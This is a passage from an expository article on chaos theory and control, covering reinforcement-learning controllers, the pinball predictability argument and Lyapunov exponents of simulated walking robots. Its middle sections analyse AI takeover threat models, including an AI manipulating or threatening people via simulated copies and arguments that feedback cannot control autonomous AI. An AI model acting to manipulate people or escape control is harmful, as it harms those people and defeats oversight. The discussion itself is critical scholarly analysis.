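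A third program, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), achieved the highest return on every system except the logistic map and needed about a fifth of the training time of the other two programs. It adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of learning a distribution of returns, and it chooses actions at random from a bell curve, which smooths the fractal landscape of returns. QR-DQN came close to PPO's return on the double gyre but not on the ABC flow. PPO also used a different network and collected its data from 32 simulations in parallel, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random actions. Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore claim only that distributional learning makes DQN-style training more stable, and they suggest combining it with a method like PPO.

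## Pinball, and whether greater intelligence can outrun chaos

The controllers of the logistic map waited until the state came close to the target and then corrected it at every step, so they never had to predict its path. The difference between predicting a system and controlling it also matters in a debate about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any person. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in 2023 that chaos limits what such a machine could do. Its main example is a game of pinball, and its critics answer that a good player does not need to predict the ball.

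### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers three disks near the top of a pinball table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and they form an equilateral triangle with gaps L of 5 cm. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so its speed stays constant. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

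Suppose that the ball heads for a disk along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. It strikes the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ, and its outgoing path makes an angle of 2θ with its incoming one. Now send a second ball along a parallel line a tiny distance db to the side. Differentiating the formula for b gives db = R cos θ dθ, so the second ball meets a surface tilted by an extra dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the two outgoing paths differ in direction by 2dθ. The next disk is at least L away. By the time the balls reach it, they are apart by at least

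2L dθ = (2L/R)·db/cos θ ≥ (2L/R)·db.

With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold per bounce. At that rate, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the diameter of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls start an atom's diameter apart and one then hits the next disk in the middle, the other misses it.

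This is the horizon formula with λ = ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce, so aiming a thousand times more precisely adds only 4.3 bounces.

Some of the simplifications make the ball look more predictable than it is. Heninger assumes that both balls start with exactly the same velocity, and he ignores that their paths are already spreading apart when they reach the second and later disks. For a ball that bounces straight back and forth between two disks, including this spreading raises the factor to about 6.9 and shortens the horizon to about ten bounces.

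Other simplifications make the estimated horizon too short. The calculation treats the ball as a point, but a standard pinball is 2.7 cm across, so its centre moves as if the disks were wider and closer together. This lowers the factor to about 3 and extends the horizon to about 17 bounces. Heninger also says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. For an 80-gram ball, the principle allows a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would give 22 bounces at a factor of 5, although heat and tiny flaws in the disks would spoil the forecast long before that. Even with both corrections, the horizon is only about 32 bounces, so the conclusion about forecasting holds even though the exact number is doubtful.

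### The ceiling that AI Impacts infers

Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, however intelligent they are and however good their simulation and equipment. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the ball better than people after eight bounces, but it would soon reach the same limit.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) extends this to chaotic systems in general. Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as something with unlimited computing power and memory that still obeys the laws of physics. Such a machine may have little advantage over people at tasks that are very easy, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do them well. They count long-range prediction of chaotic systems among the hard tasks, because better measurement brings only logarithmic returns there. They say intelligence becomes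 much less useful without better predictions to plan with.

They acknowledge that people can already predict the statistics of the motion in fairly simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence might do so better. But they name two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics may be unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, the starting state determines which of several long-run behaviours the system settles into, so there is no single long-run distribution.

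In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts discusses stories in which an AI wins by saying something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events. It calls such plans ridiculous because some link in the chain would be chaotic, but admits that few people's worries depend on them. It also lists a more important consequence of chaos, which is that people may already be close to the best possible skill at some tasks. This would make it easier to resist a hostile AI.

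Some researchers use the difficulty of whole brain emulation, a simulation of a brain detailed enough to behave like the original, as an upper bound on the difficulty of building human-level AI. According to AI Impacts, the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons is typically less than a second, so where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon behave differently from the original. This would also prevent an AI from manipulating people by testing messages on accurate copies of them, or from threatening them with such copies. It would also restrict acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate bargain by predicting each other.

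AI Impacts cautions that it is hard to prove that a complicated real system is chaotic, and that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, make it irrelevant, or control which chaotic pattern occurs. It also doubts Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that, because detailed prediction matters less over long periods, people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. It adds that many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even under chaos.

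### Foreseeing and steering

Critics accept that the ball's path is unpredictable but reject Heninger's claim that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. According to his own essay, professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. Heninger takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. The critics say that players can continue this way until they are exhausted, so we cannot infer anything about the highest possible score from the twelve-bounce limit.

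The critics also point out that a player who can act at every bounce doesn't need to predict the twelfth bounce. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast controllers hold it in place without predicting its behavior far ahead. A player determined to get a high score could also change the game by adding flippers or moving the ball with a magnet.

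A third reply is that an AI would have to outperform people, not overcome the physical limits on prediction. A pinball player with perfect timing who never got tired would win almost every competition without predicting ten bounces ahead. Critics add that the ceiling argument would apply equally to people, who have still travelled to the moon. To show that a superintelligence would gain little, AI Impacts would need evidence that people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, which chaos theory cannot provide.

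Some participants in the debate defended a narrower version of the argument, that a controller must continuously observe and adjust a chaotic system to keep it on plan. Opponents who react quickly can cancel a small intervention before it grows, and they can make themselves harder to predict by deciding at random. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people might partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjusted their actions daily. The pinball calculation therefore counts against a plan that consists of one remark followed by a long chain of events, but much less against an AI that watches the results and keeps adjusting.

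### How much information steering needs

We can make the dispute precise by asking how much a controller has to learn at each bounce. Suppose it knows only that the ball's deviation from the desired path lies in an interval of width W. By the next bounce, the interval has stretched to 5W. Pushing the ball moves the interval but does not shrink it, so only a new measurement can reduce the uncertainty. If the measurement arrives as one of M possible messages, it can narrow the interval to one of M equal parts, each of width 5W/M. The uncertainty therefore stays bounded only if M is at least 5, so each message must carry at least log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits.

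The data-rate theorem generalises this. A linear system may have several independent directions in which deviations grow, with growth factors a₁, a₂ and so on. To stabilise it, the feedback has to carry more bits per step than

log₂|a₁| + log₂|a₂| + …,

where the sum includes only factors larger than 1 in size. Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of the theorem in the early 2000s, and Nair (2009) and co-authors extended it to arbitrarily large disturbances and to communication links whose capacity varies over time. A chaotic system is not linear, but it is approximately linear close to a path that the controller is trying to hold. The pinball has one direction in which deviations grow and one in which they shrink, so it needs only the 2.32 bits.

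Disturbances raise the requirement slightly, because every bounce adds new uncertainty. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) study a system with one growth factor a and random noise, whose controller receives one of M messages per step. They prove that the smallest M that is enough to stabilize the system is the whole-number part of a, plus one. For a = 5 this is six messages, or 2.58 bits. In their scheme, the messages cover a wider range when the deviation is larger, and the controller uses earlier messages to interpret the latest one.

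Locating a ball to within an atom's width on a scale of 2 cm takes 27.6 bits, because it means picking out one of 200 million positions. A forecast that starts with this precision loses the same 2.32 bits at every bounce, so it lasts 27.6/2.32, or 11.9, bounces. A forecast for a thousand bounces would need about 2,300 more bits at the launch, which means reducing the initial error by a further factor of about 10⁶⁹¹. Steering the ball for a thousand bounces also takes about 2,300 bits, but only two or three are needed at each bounce, and an ordinary sensor can supply them.

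### Sensors, delays and weak actuators

Heninger's player could keep the ball in play forever if it travelled straight back and forth between the centres of two disks. This path is an unstable cycle. Let x(t) be the ball's distance from it at bounce t, and suppose that an electromagnet under the board can shift the point where the ball next arrives by u(t). Using Heninger's factor,

x(t+1) = 5x(t) − u(t).

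A sensor reads x(t) with an error s(t) of at most e in either direction. If the controller sets u(t) to five times the reading, the old deviation cancels and x(t+1) = −5s(t), so the ball is never more than 5e from the target path. To keep it within 1 mm, the sensor must be accurate to within 0.2 mm. With the same sensor and tolerance, a forecaster has a prediction horizon of exactly one bounce, yet the controller can keep the ball within 1 mm indefinitely.

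Delay limits the controller more than a lack of information does. At a speed of 1 m/s the ball makes up to 20 bounces per second, and holding it takes about 46 bits per second, far less than any video camera delivers. If the controller acts on a reading that is d bounces old, the reading's initial error e has already grown by a factor of 5ᵈ, and the deviation can reach 5ᵈ⁺¹e. The table shows the precision needed to keep the ball within 1 mm.

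| Age of the reading, in bounces | Age in seconds | Largest permissible sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 mm |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 mm |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0003 mm |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.0000001 mm |

A person's reaction time is roughly four bounces, so nobody could hold the ball by hand. A machine that reacts within one bounce could do it with a cheap sensor, but with a delay of nine bounces, the sensor would need to be precise to one atom. Heninger's forecaster is the extreme case because it measures the ball only once, at launch.

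The magnet also has to be strong enough. A ball that is 1 mm off course will be 5 mm off at the next disk, so the magnet has to shift it by at least 4 mm to stop the deviation from growing. If the largest possible shift is U, the controller can hold deviations of up to U/4, and anything larger grows despite its efforts. The limited window of the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke arises in the same way. Together the three limits give

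5ᵈ⁺¹e ≤ U/4.

A more precise sensor can therefore make up for a weaker magnet, and vice versa. A delay is harder to make up for because it appears in the exponent.

If the link between sensor and controller sometimes garbles messages, its average capacity alone does not determine whether control is possible. An undetected mistake grows fivefold at every bounce, so the controller must correct old mistakes quickly. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses a stricter measure, the rate at which a link can carry bits while the probability of error in older bits keeps falling. To keep the mean squared deviation of the pinball bounded, that probability must fall about 25-fold per bounce. The paper proves that control is possible above the required rate, even with bounded sensor noise, bounded disturbances and a delay in the loop.

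Heninger and Johnson are thus right that thinking harder cannot make up for missing measurements, but steering is limited by sensors, reaction times and actuators, which a superintelligence might improve. How much it would need to improve them depends on the system. The pinball has only one direction in which small errors grow, while the atmosphere has an enormous number, and a controller would have to measure and push along all of them to hold the whole atmosphere on a chosen path. Controlling a single hurricane might require far less.

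### The claim that no feedback is enough

A small group of writers argues that feedback could never control a sufficiently autonomous AI. In *Limits to Control*, Remmelt Ellen defines a fully autonomous AI as an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning from its environment and maintains itself without people or other living things. Controlling it would mean detecting and modelling its effects, comparing them with what people want, and correcting the difference.

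Ellen's essay *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, which draws on Forrest Landry's work, argues that an AI can track and correct only some of its effects, because its control signals are a tiny fraction of all the physical signals its components send into the world. Nonlinear processes can amplify small random errors into large ones. Some uncorrected effects happen to help the components that caused them to survive or multiply, so those components become more common over time. Ellen calls this substrate-needs convergence, because the selection favours whatever conditions the hardware needs. Chip production, for example, involves temperatures at which people could not live. He concludes that such an AI would necessarily make the planet uninhabitable for humans, whatever goals its designers gave it.

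One commenter on the essay replied that its argument shows at most that control is difficult in practice. He pointed out that societies can resist a tempting benefit for many generations, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows, and that a superhuman AI might resist even more reliably. Ellen answered that comparisons with people fail because a self-sufficient population of machines would not depend on human survival.

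The proponents have not proved their claim. Ellen says the essay contains no formal reasoning, and *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on a proof, acknowledges that no theorem yet derives the claim from well-supported premises. Anders Sandberg, who advised the project, proposed starting with a toy model in which simple computer circuits stand for the AI and its control system. Researchers would vary how complex the circuits are and how thoroughly they mix information, to find when the control system can still guarantee a desired output. Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, held in June 2025, treated the idea that people can keep enough control over increasingly autonomous AI as a hypothesis needing investigation, and listed a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron as forthcoming.

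*On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists several proven limits from control theory, including uncontrollable systems, which have states that no control signal can reach, and unobservable states, which a controller can never determine. But these results show only that certain kinds of systems are beyond control, and someone still has to show that an autonomous AI is one of them.

Tracking only a small share of effects does not by itself make a controller inadequate. A thermostat tracks almost none of the air movements in a room and still holds the temperature, because most of those movements do not build up into a change that matters. Ellen himself says the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control. For a linear system, one can answer this with the data-rate theorem, by comparing the feedback rate with the growth rates of the deviations. A proof about autonomous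 AI would need a similar comparison, covering every effect that could grow large enough to endanger people.

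## Simulated walking robots

A walking robot's controller receives a new reading at every step, and the robot's motors are strong enough to correct small deviations before they grow. In principle, the controller could keep the gait steady, as the magnet holds the pinball. Training does not guarantee this, because the reward covers only what the designer chose to measure.

Young and Pugeault tested this in 2024 on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated machines. In the simplest task, the controller pushes a small weight to a target. In two others, it balances a pole on a cart, and in one of these it has to swing the pole up first. In three more, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run. In the last, a flat "cheetah" with one front leg and one back leg has to run. The walker and the cheetah have 18 state variables each, including the angle and angular velocity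 of every joint.

Young and Pugeault trained controllers with three reinforcement learning programs, using three random seeds for each. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) learn directly from recorded experience. Dreamer V3 first learns a model of the machine and then trains the controller inside that model. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, with a maximum reward of one point per step.

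### Measuring the exponents

To estimate the Lyapunov exponents, they used a method by the physicist Giancarlo Benettin and his co-authors. It starts several copies of the machine, each displaced by 0.0001 along a different direction of the state space. After ten steps, it records how far each copy has moved from the original, resets the separations to 0.0001 and repeats. It also keeps the displacements at right angles, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth. After 100 rounds, each exponent is the average logarithm of the growth in one direction, divided by the ten steps in a round. If the largest separation typically grows fivefold in a round, λ is (ln 5)/10, or 0.16 per step.

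The exponents are measured per environment step, and one of the paper's examples supports this. Tilting the torso of a SAC walker by an extra 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge significantly after about 50 steps. Growth from 0.0005 to 5 degrees in 50 steps requires a rate of ln(10,000)/50, or 0.18 per step, which is of the same order as the exponents measured for walkers.

When the controller did nothing, the largest exponent was zero in every task. One would expect this of a limp walker on a flat floor, because if it starts a millimetre further to the right, that difference neither grows nor fades. SAC and TD3 made the exponent negative for the weight and the pole, where the reward favours staying in one place. Dreamer V3 made even these tasks slightly chaotic. All three programs made the walker and the cheetah chaotic in every task.

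Young and Pugeault call a system chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and the sum of all its exponents is negative. A negative sum means that volumes in the state space shrink, but passing this test does not prove that the motion is bounded. If one deviation grows by 30% per step while another halves, the sum is negative but the first deviation still grows without limit. This is a minor concern for the walker, because its joints and motors limit everything except the distance it travels.

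### What a finite run can mistake for chaos

An exponent measured over 1,000 steps can be positive without any chaos. Suppose two walkers have the same regular gait but slightly different speeds. Their separation grows in proportion to time, and if it becomes a thousand times larger over the run, the estimate is (ln 1000)/1000, or 0.007 per step. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) describes a common precaution, discarding the first 100 steps so that the system settles before measurement begins. This removes the effect of the start but not of a steady drift. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026), which studies a simplified model of a component of language models, reports two simulations that had positive estimates even though they repeated themselves to within rounding error, without classifying them as chaotic on that basis.

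Footfalls can cause a different error. If one copy's foot lands just before the other's, their velocities briefly differ by a large amount, however close the copies were. If the method rescales the separation at that moment, it records growth that would mostly have vanished once the second foot landed. A false jump in separation from 0.0001 to 0.1 adds 0.007 to the exponent of a 1,000-step run. An exponent of 0.16 would require about 23 such jumps in the 100 rounds, but the cheetah's 0.034 under Dreamer V3 would require only five.

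Neither error is likely to explain the walker's exponents. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) calculated exponents from the derivatives of the motion instead of from displaced copies, and again found clearly positive values for the walker. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh and Ravindran, 2022) found positive exponents for trained controllers of four jointed machines that never touch the ground, so sensitivity does not require contact. However, it measured only until the machine reached its goal, so its values describe the approach and not the long-run motion.

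### Training against chaos

Young and Pugeault then added a term to Dreamer V3's training that penalises diverging paths. Dreamer's surrogate model is random, so its predictions from the same state differ slightly each time. At each training update, the modified program generates three futures and sums the variance of their predicted states and of the model's internal memory over a short horizon. The controller thus learns to favour actions that keep the three futures close together.

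This variance is a rough stand-in for the Lyapunov exponent because it also contains the model's own uncertainty, and because Dreamer's default horizon is only 15 steps, over which a walker with λ = 0.16 amplifies a small difference about elevenfold. The table gives the average exponents and rewards for Dreamer V3 with and without the penalty.

| Task | λ, ordinary | λ, with penalty | Reward, ordinary | Reward, with penalty |
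|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cartpole balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The penalty removed the chaos only for the point mass, and it raised the exponent for the cartpole swing-up. With an initial error of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the walker's prediction horizon increased from 41 steps to 106 for standing, but only from 43 to 49 for walking. Young and Pugeault also added random errors to the controllers' observations in six of the tasks. The penalty improved the reward in four and made little difference for the standing walker and the cheetah.

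Their 2026 method, GIFT (global stabilisation via intrinsic fine tuning), achieves much larger reductions and can start from an existing controller. It first records 128 runs of the trained controller and keeps the one with the highest reward as a reference. It then replaces the task's reward with one that depends on the distance d between the robot's next observation and a target:

new reward = 1/(κ²d² + 1), with κ² = 17/3.

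The target is the point in the reference run that follows the one closest to the robot's current observation. The reward is 1 at the target and 0.15 at a distance of 1 from it.

Young and Pugeault attribute the original chaos to what the task's reward omits. For example, a simulated humanoid's walking reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the controller has no incentive to correct a deviation in an arm or leg. The new reward covers every observed variable. The explanation is incomplete, because Dreamer V3 made the pole tasks chaotic even though SAC and TD3 made them stable with the same rewards.

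For a SAC walker that had learned to walk, GIFT reduced the exponent from 0.0661 to 0.0047, while the task reward barely changed (975.7 to 974.4). With the same error and tolerance as before, the prediction horizon rises from 105 steps to about 1,500, which is longer than a run. Chaos is therefore not necessary for walking well. The new exponent is about as small as the error from a steady drift, so the remaining motion may not be chaotic. GIFT's reward permits such drift because a robot that is slightly ahead in its stride gets a target that is also slightly ahead.

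These results make the 2024 penalty seem outdated, although the two papers use different training programs and simulators, so their exponents are not directly comparable. The GIFT paper reports a roughly tenfold drop in the exponent for both SAC and PPO, which was also used in the logistic-map experiments, but its figures support this only for SAC, where the exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56. With PPO, the largest drop was about threefold, and the walking robot's exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526.

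### How chaos can roughen the return

Chaos also affects training, because a small change to the controller can lead to a very different path. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) examines how much this can change the discounted return. With discount factor γ, a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, so the weights shrink at a rate of −ln γ per step, while small separations grow at the rate λ.

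If λ is below −ln γ, the weights shrink faster than the paths separate. A change of size δ in the starting state then alters the return by at most a constant times δ, so the return is Lipschitz continuous. If λ is above −ln γ, the guarantee weakens to a constant times δ^α, where

α = −ln γ/λ.

This is called Hölder continuity with exponent α. The same guarantee holds for a small change in the controller's parameters. Wang and colleagues assume that the state stays bounded, that the dynamics, the reward and the controller are locally Lipschitz, and that the distance between nearby paths grows no faster than a constant times e^(λt).

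We can derive the formula from the prediction horizon. Two paths that start δ apart become unrelated after about T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) steps, where Δ is the size of the region in which the machine moves. Rewards after T may differ by any amount, but they make up only a fraction γ^T of the total weight. Substituting T gives γ^T = (δ/Δ)^α. The steps before T contribute a difference that shrinks with δ in the same way.

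For γ = 0.99, a common choice, the threshold −ln γ is 0.01005 per step. A walker with λ = 0.16 is far above it, with α = 0.063. Halving the guaranteed bound on the change in return then requires a perturbation smaller by a factor of 2^(0.16/0.01005), or about 62,000. Below the threshold, halving the perturbation would be enough. GIFT brought five of its six SAC controllers below the threshold for γ = 0.99. The sixth, for the running walker, ended just above it at 0.0106.

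These numbers are upper bounds on the change in return, not measurements of it. If δ is a thousandth of Δ, this walker's horizon is 43 steps, and the rewards after it have 65% of the total weight. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 100, so the steps after the horizon could change the return by up to 65. But if the walker earns between 0.9 and 1 at every step regardless of how its legs move, those later steps can change the return by at most 6.5.

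Wang and colleagues conclude that the return may have no gradient for policy training to follow. Their theorem does not prove this for walkers, because it only sets an upper limit on how rough the return can be. They give an example where the roughness reaches that limit. The controller in the example keeps multiplying the state by a number above 1 until the state hits a wall, so a state of exactly zero stays at zero while every other state moves to a wall. The return has a sharp corner at zero, but the system is unstable rather than chaotic.

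The evidence for robots comes from numerical experiments that vary a controller's parameters at random with standard deviation σ and measure the variance of the return. This variance is proportional to σ² if the return is smooth and to σ^(2α) if it is rougher. For a single pendulum, the measured power was 1.98, close to the smooth value of 2. The acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, gave α = 0.43. For the hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the return along one direction in parameter space was nearly a straight line at γ = 0.8, slightly rough at 0.9 and extremely jagged at 0.99, consistent with the formula. However, all these controllers had random parameters, so the experiments show how the return depends on the parameters only at the start of training.

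The return landscape can look much smoother at the end of training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted the return around trained controllers of the hopper, cheetah, walker and humanoid and found almost spherical peaks. Such plots can miss roughness finer than their resolution, but they make it doubtful that trained robots generally have fractal landscapes.

### Smoothing by random actions

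PPO and similar programs draw each training action from a bell curve around the network's output, with standard deviation σ. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that averaging over these actions smooths the landscape just as diffusion smooths hot and cold spots, with σ² in the role of time. A ripple of wavelength L keeps a fraction e^(−2π²σ²/L²) of its height. The total-variation bound for the logistic map also relies on blurring by a bell curve.

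For example, with σ = 0.05, ripples of wavelength 0.1 keep 0.7% of their height, while features of wavelength 1 keep 95%. The program can then follow the broad slopes without getting caught in the ripples. With σ = 0.005, the ripples keep 95% of their height. With σ = 0.5, the features of wavelength 1 keep only 0.7% of theirs, so the program may miss the peak it was meant to find.

Wang and colleagues trained a hopper to stand, using four values of σ and five random seeds for each. Training went well at 0.05 and 0.5 but was unstable at 0.005 and 5. At σ = 0.05, the return was fractal around the random starting controller but smooth around the trained one, which kept the hopper upright. Training with random actions had thus moved the controller out of the fractal region.

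Smoothing also hurts training when the best controller occupies a very narrow peak. A simulated drone with two propellers flips over unless both push equally hard, so even a slight deviation from the best controller ruins the return. When Wang and colleagues started training from the best controller, performance collapsed after one round and never recovered. This system is not chaotic, so a rough landscape does not prove chaos either.

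Removing the randomness after training raises a further difficulty, because the smoothed return may be a poor guide to how the controller will perform without random actions. Reducing σ to zero is like running heat diffusion backwards, where tiny differences in the smoothed pattern can correspond to enormous differences in the original. The analogy is only partly exact, because it treats the value of each action as fixed, whereas changing σ also changes the later actions and therefore that value.

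The best amount of randomness depends on the machine. In *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018), all the noise levels tested on the simulated cheetah led to similar final rewards.

### Returns near a trained controller

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much small parameter changes alter the returns of controllers taken from real training runs. They collected 600 controllers for a simulated ant, 200 each from TD3, SAC and PPO, at different stages of training. They made 1,000 slightly different copies of each controller by applying one training update, computed from different data for each copy. They ran every copy once, without randomness and from the same starting state, so any spread in the returns came from the parameter changes.

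Controllers with the same average return often had very different spreads of returns. To measure the risk of failure, Rahn and colleagues calculated how often a copy earned less than half of the most common return. For many controllers, up to roughly 10% of the updates produced such a copy. Of two hopper controllers with similar average returns, the one with a wide spread used a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the one with a narrow spread hopped upright and was sometimes slower.

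They also compared successful copies with failing ones step by step. Both usually earned almost the same rewards until the failing copy suddenly misstepped. A failing walker fell, which ended the run, while a failing cheetah got stuck in a low-reward position and only sometimes recovered. The cheetah's motion has two nearly separate long-run behaviours, like that of the delivery robot that almost never strays but, once it has, almost never returns. A small change to the controller can then greatly change the share of time spent in each.

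Rahn and colleagues made controllers safer by estimating the lowest returns likely after each update and rejecting updates that lowered them. After only 40 updates, this had reduced the risk of failure more than ordinary training did. A newer paper, *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026), compares this rejection rule with a method based on distributional reinforcement learning. The method also penalises high kurtosis, or frequent extreme values, in the learned distribution. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over ten seeds.

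| Robot | Ordinary PPO | With rejection rule | With learned distribution | With distribution and kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| Cheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the walker's spread by 75%. Learning the distribution without the penalty made the spread worse, so the penalty was responsible for the improvement. The penalty did better than the rejection rule on three of the four robots, but it increased the cheetah's spread by 56%. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where PPO's own estimates of the return do not follow the return's real fluctuations, and PPO's estimates were best on the cheetah. Four robots are too few to confirm this.

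The training method can also affect how large a parameter change a controller tolerates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolution strategies, which try out random parameter changes and move towards the better ones. On simple control and grid-world tasks, controllers trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO did, depending on how the limit was defined. The comparison did not include walking robots.

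### Does chaos make a walker unreliable?

Young and Pugeault's own results show a weaker link between positive exponents and unreliable behaviour than they infer. They conclude from the exponents that nobody can guarantee safe and reliable behaviour, but Dreamer's walker had an exponent of 0.16 and still earned 949 of 1,000 points, so it must have stayed upright and moved at about the right speed most of the time. Ramesh and Ravindran's program also solved all four of their sensitive tasks when its surrogate model had the laws of mechanics built in, although it failed three of them when the model was an ordinary neural network. On the task with the largest average exponent, controlling a cart that carries a three-link pole, the successful version earned an average return of 917.

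A robot can also be highly predictable because its controller has failed, for example when it has fallen over and lies still. In the GIFT experiments, PPO never learned to control the humanoid. It scored only 12 points for running, compared with 282 for SAC, but its exponent was far lower, at 0.0096 compared with 0.2058.

A chaotic gait can have a steady rhythm. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) found that a TD3 controller for the cheetah moves through a nearly repeating sequence of phases. If the timing and position of each footfall vary slightly from one cycle to the next, two runs can soon be out of step while their average speed and posture stay the same. It may therefore be possible to predict how far the robot will have walked after 200 steps, even though the position of its left foot can be predicted only a short time ahead.

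Young and Pugeault also found positive exponents for the rewards of the walker and the cheetah. But an exponent measures how fast a small difference grows, not how large it eventually becomes. A reward that fluctuates chaotically between 0.95 and 0.97 has a positive exponent, although its total over 1,000 steps can vary by at most 20 points.

The stronger evidence comes from runs that went wrong. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of a tiny initial displacement of a SAC walker, some runs earned far less than the average. In the GIFT experiments, a SAC humanoid fell over, but after fine-tuning it stayed upright from the same start. GIFT raised the humanoid's reward by an average of 9% across its three tasks. Most of this gain came from running, where the uncertainty is large, and the gains for standing and walking were under 3%.

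Chaos is dangerous if the varying footfalls sometimes bring the robot close to a fall. If a gait has a 0.01% chance of a fall at each simulation step, it completes 1,000 steps in 90% of runs. With a 0.1% chance, it does so in only 37%. The Lyapunov exponent could be the same in both cases, so a designer has to measure the rate of falls directly. Chaos does prevent an early forecast of which runs will end in a fall.

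Some researchers seek out instability during training. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) first rewards controllers for finding unstable configurations and only later introduces the task. Its tests include the hopper and the walker. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke saw a similar advantage in chaos, where small actions have large effects. Without friction in the joints, however, controllers rewarded for instability spun some pendulum-like machines faster and faster.

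All the exponents in this section come from simulations, where an experimenter can restart a robot from exactly the same state. With a physical robot, the experimenter knows the starting state only approximately, and noise disturbs every step. If the initial error is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.1, the horizon is 14 steps at λ = 0.16 and about 490 steps at GIFT's 0.0047. But if each step also adds an independent random error of 0.01, the total reaches 0.1 after about 100 steps even without exponential growth. Once training has removed most of the chaos, noise limits the horizon, and reducing the exponent further would extend it little.

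## Chaotic flows, and the learned models used to design their controllers

In Young and Pugeault's simulations, the walking robots became chaotic only after a controller had learned to move them. A turbulent flow, by contrast, is chaotic without any controller, and simulating it accurately can require millions of variables. Engineers want to control such flows mainly to save energy. According to *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (2026), friction between turbulent fluids and surfaces accounts for roughly a third of transport's energy use worldwide.

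Accurate simulations are slow, so researchers often test a method on a much simpler equation first, or train the controller on a surrogate model that runs faster than the real flow.

### A one-dimensional model of turbulence

The usual test case is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which physicists first used to describe ripples on a flame front. It gives the velocity v at each point x of a ring of length L:

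∂v/∂t = −v ∂v/∂x − ∂²v/∂x² − ∂⁴v/∂x⁴ + f(x, t),

where f is the controller's push. The second derivative feeds energy into the waves and the fourth derivative removes it, while the term v ∂v/∂x passes energy between waves of different lengths. A small wave with wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by its wavelength, grows at the rate k² − k⁴. Waves longer than 2π therefore grow, and shorter ones fade. On a ring shorter than 2π, no growing wave fits and the fluid comes to rest.

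Most studies use L = 22, which *Learning a model is paramount for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning control* (2023) describes as the smallest size with sustained weak turbulence. At this length, waves with one, two or three humps grow at rates of 0.07, 0.22 and 0.20 per time unit, and waves with four humps decay at 0.40.

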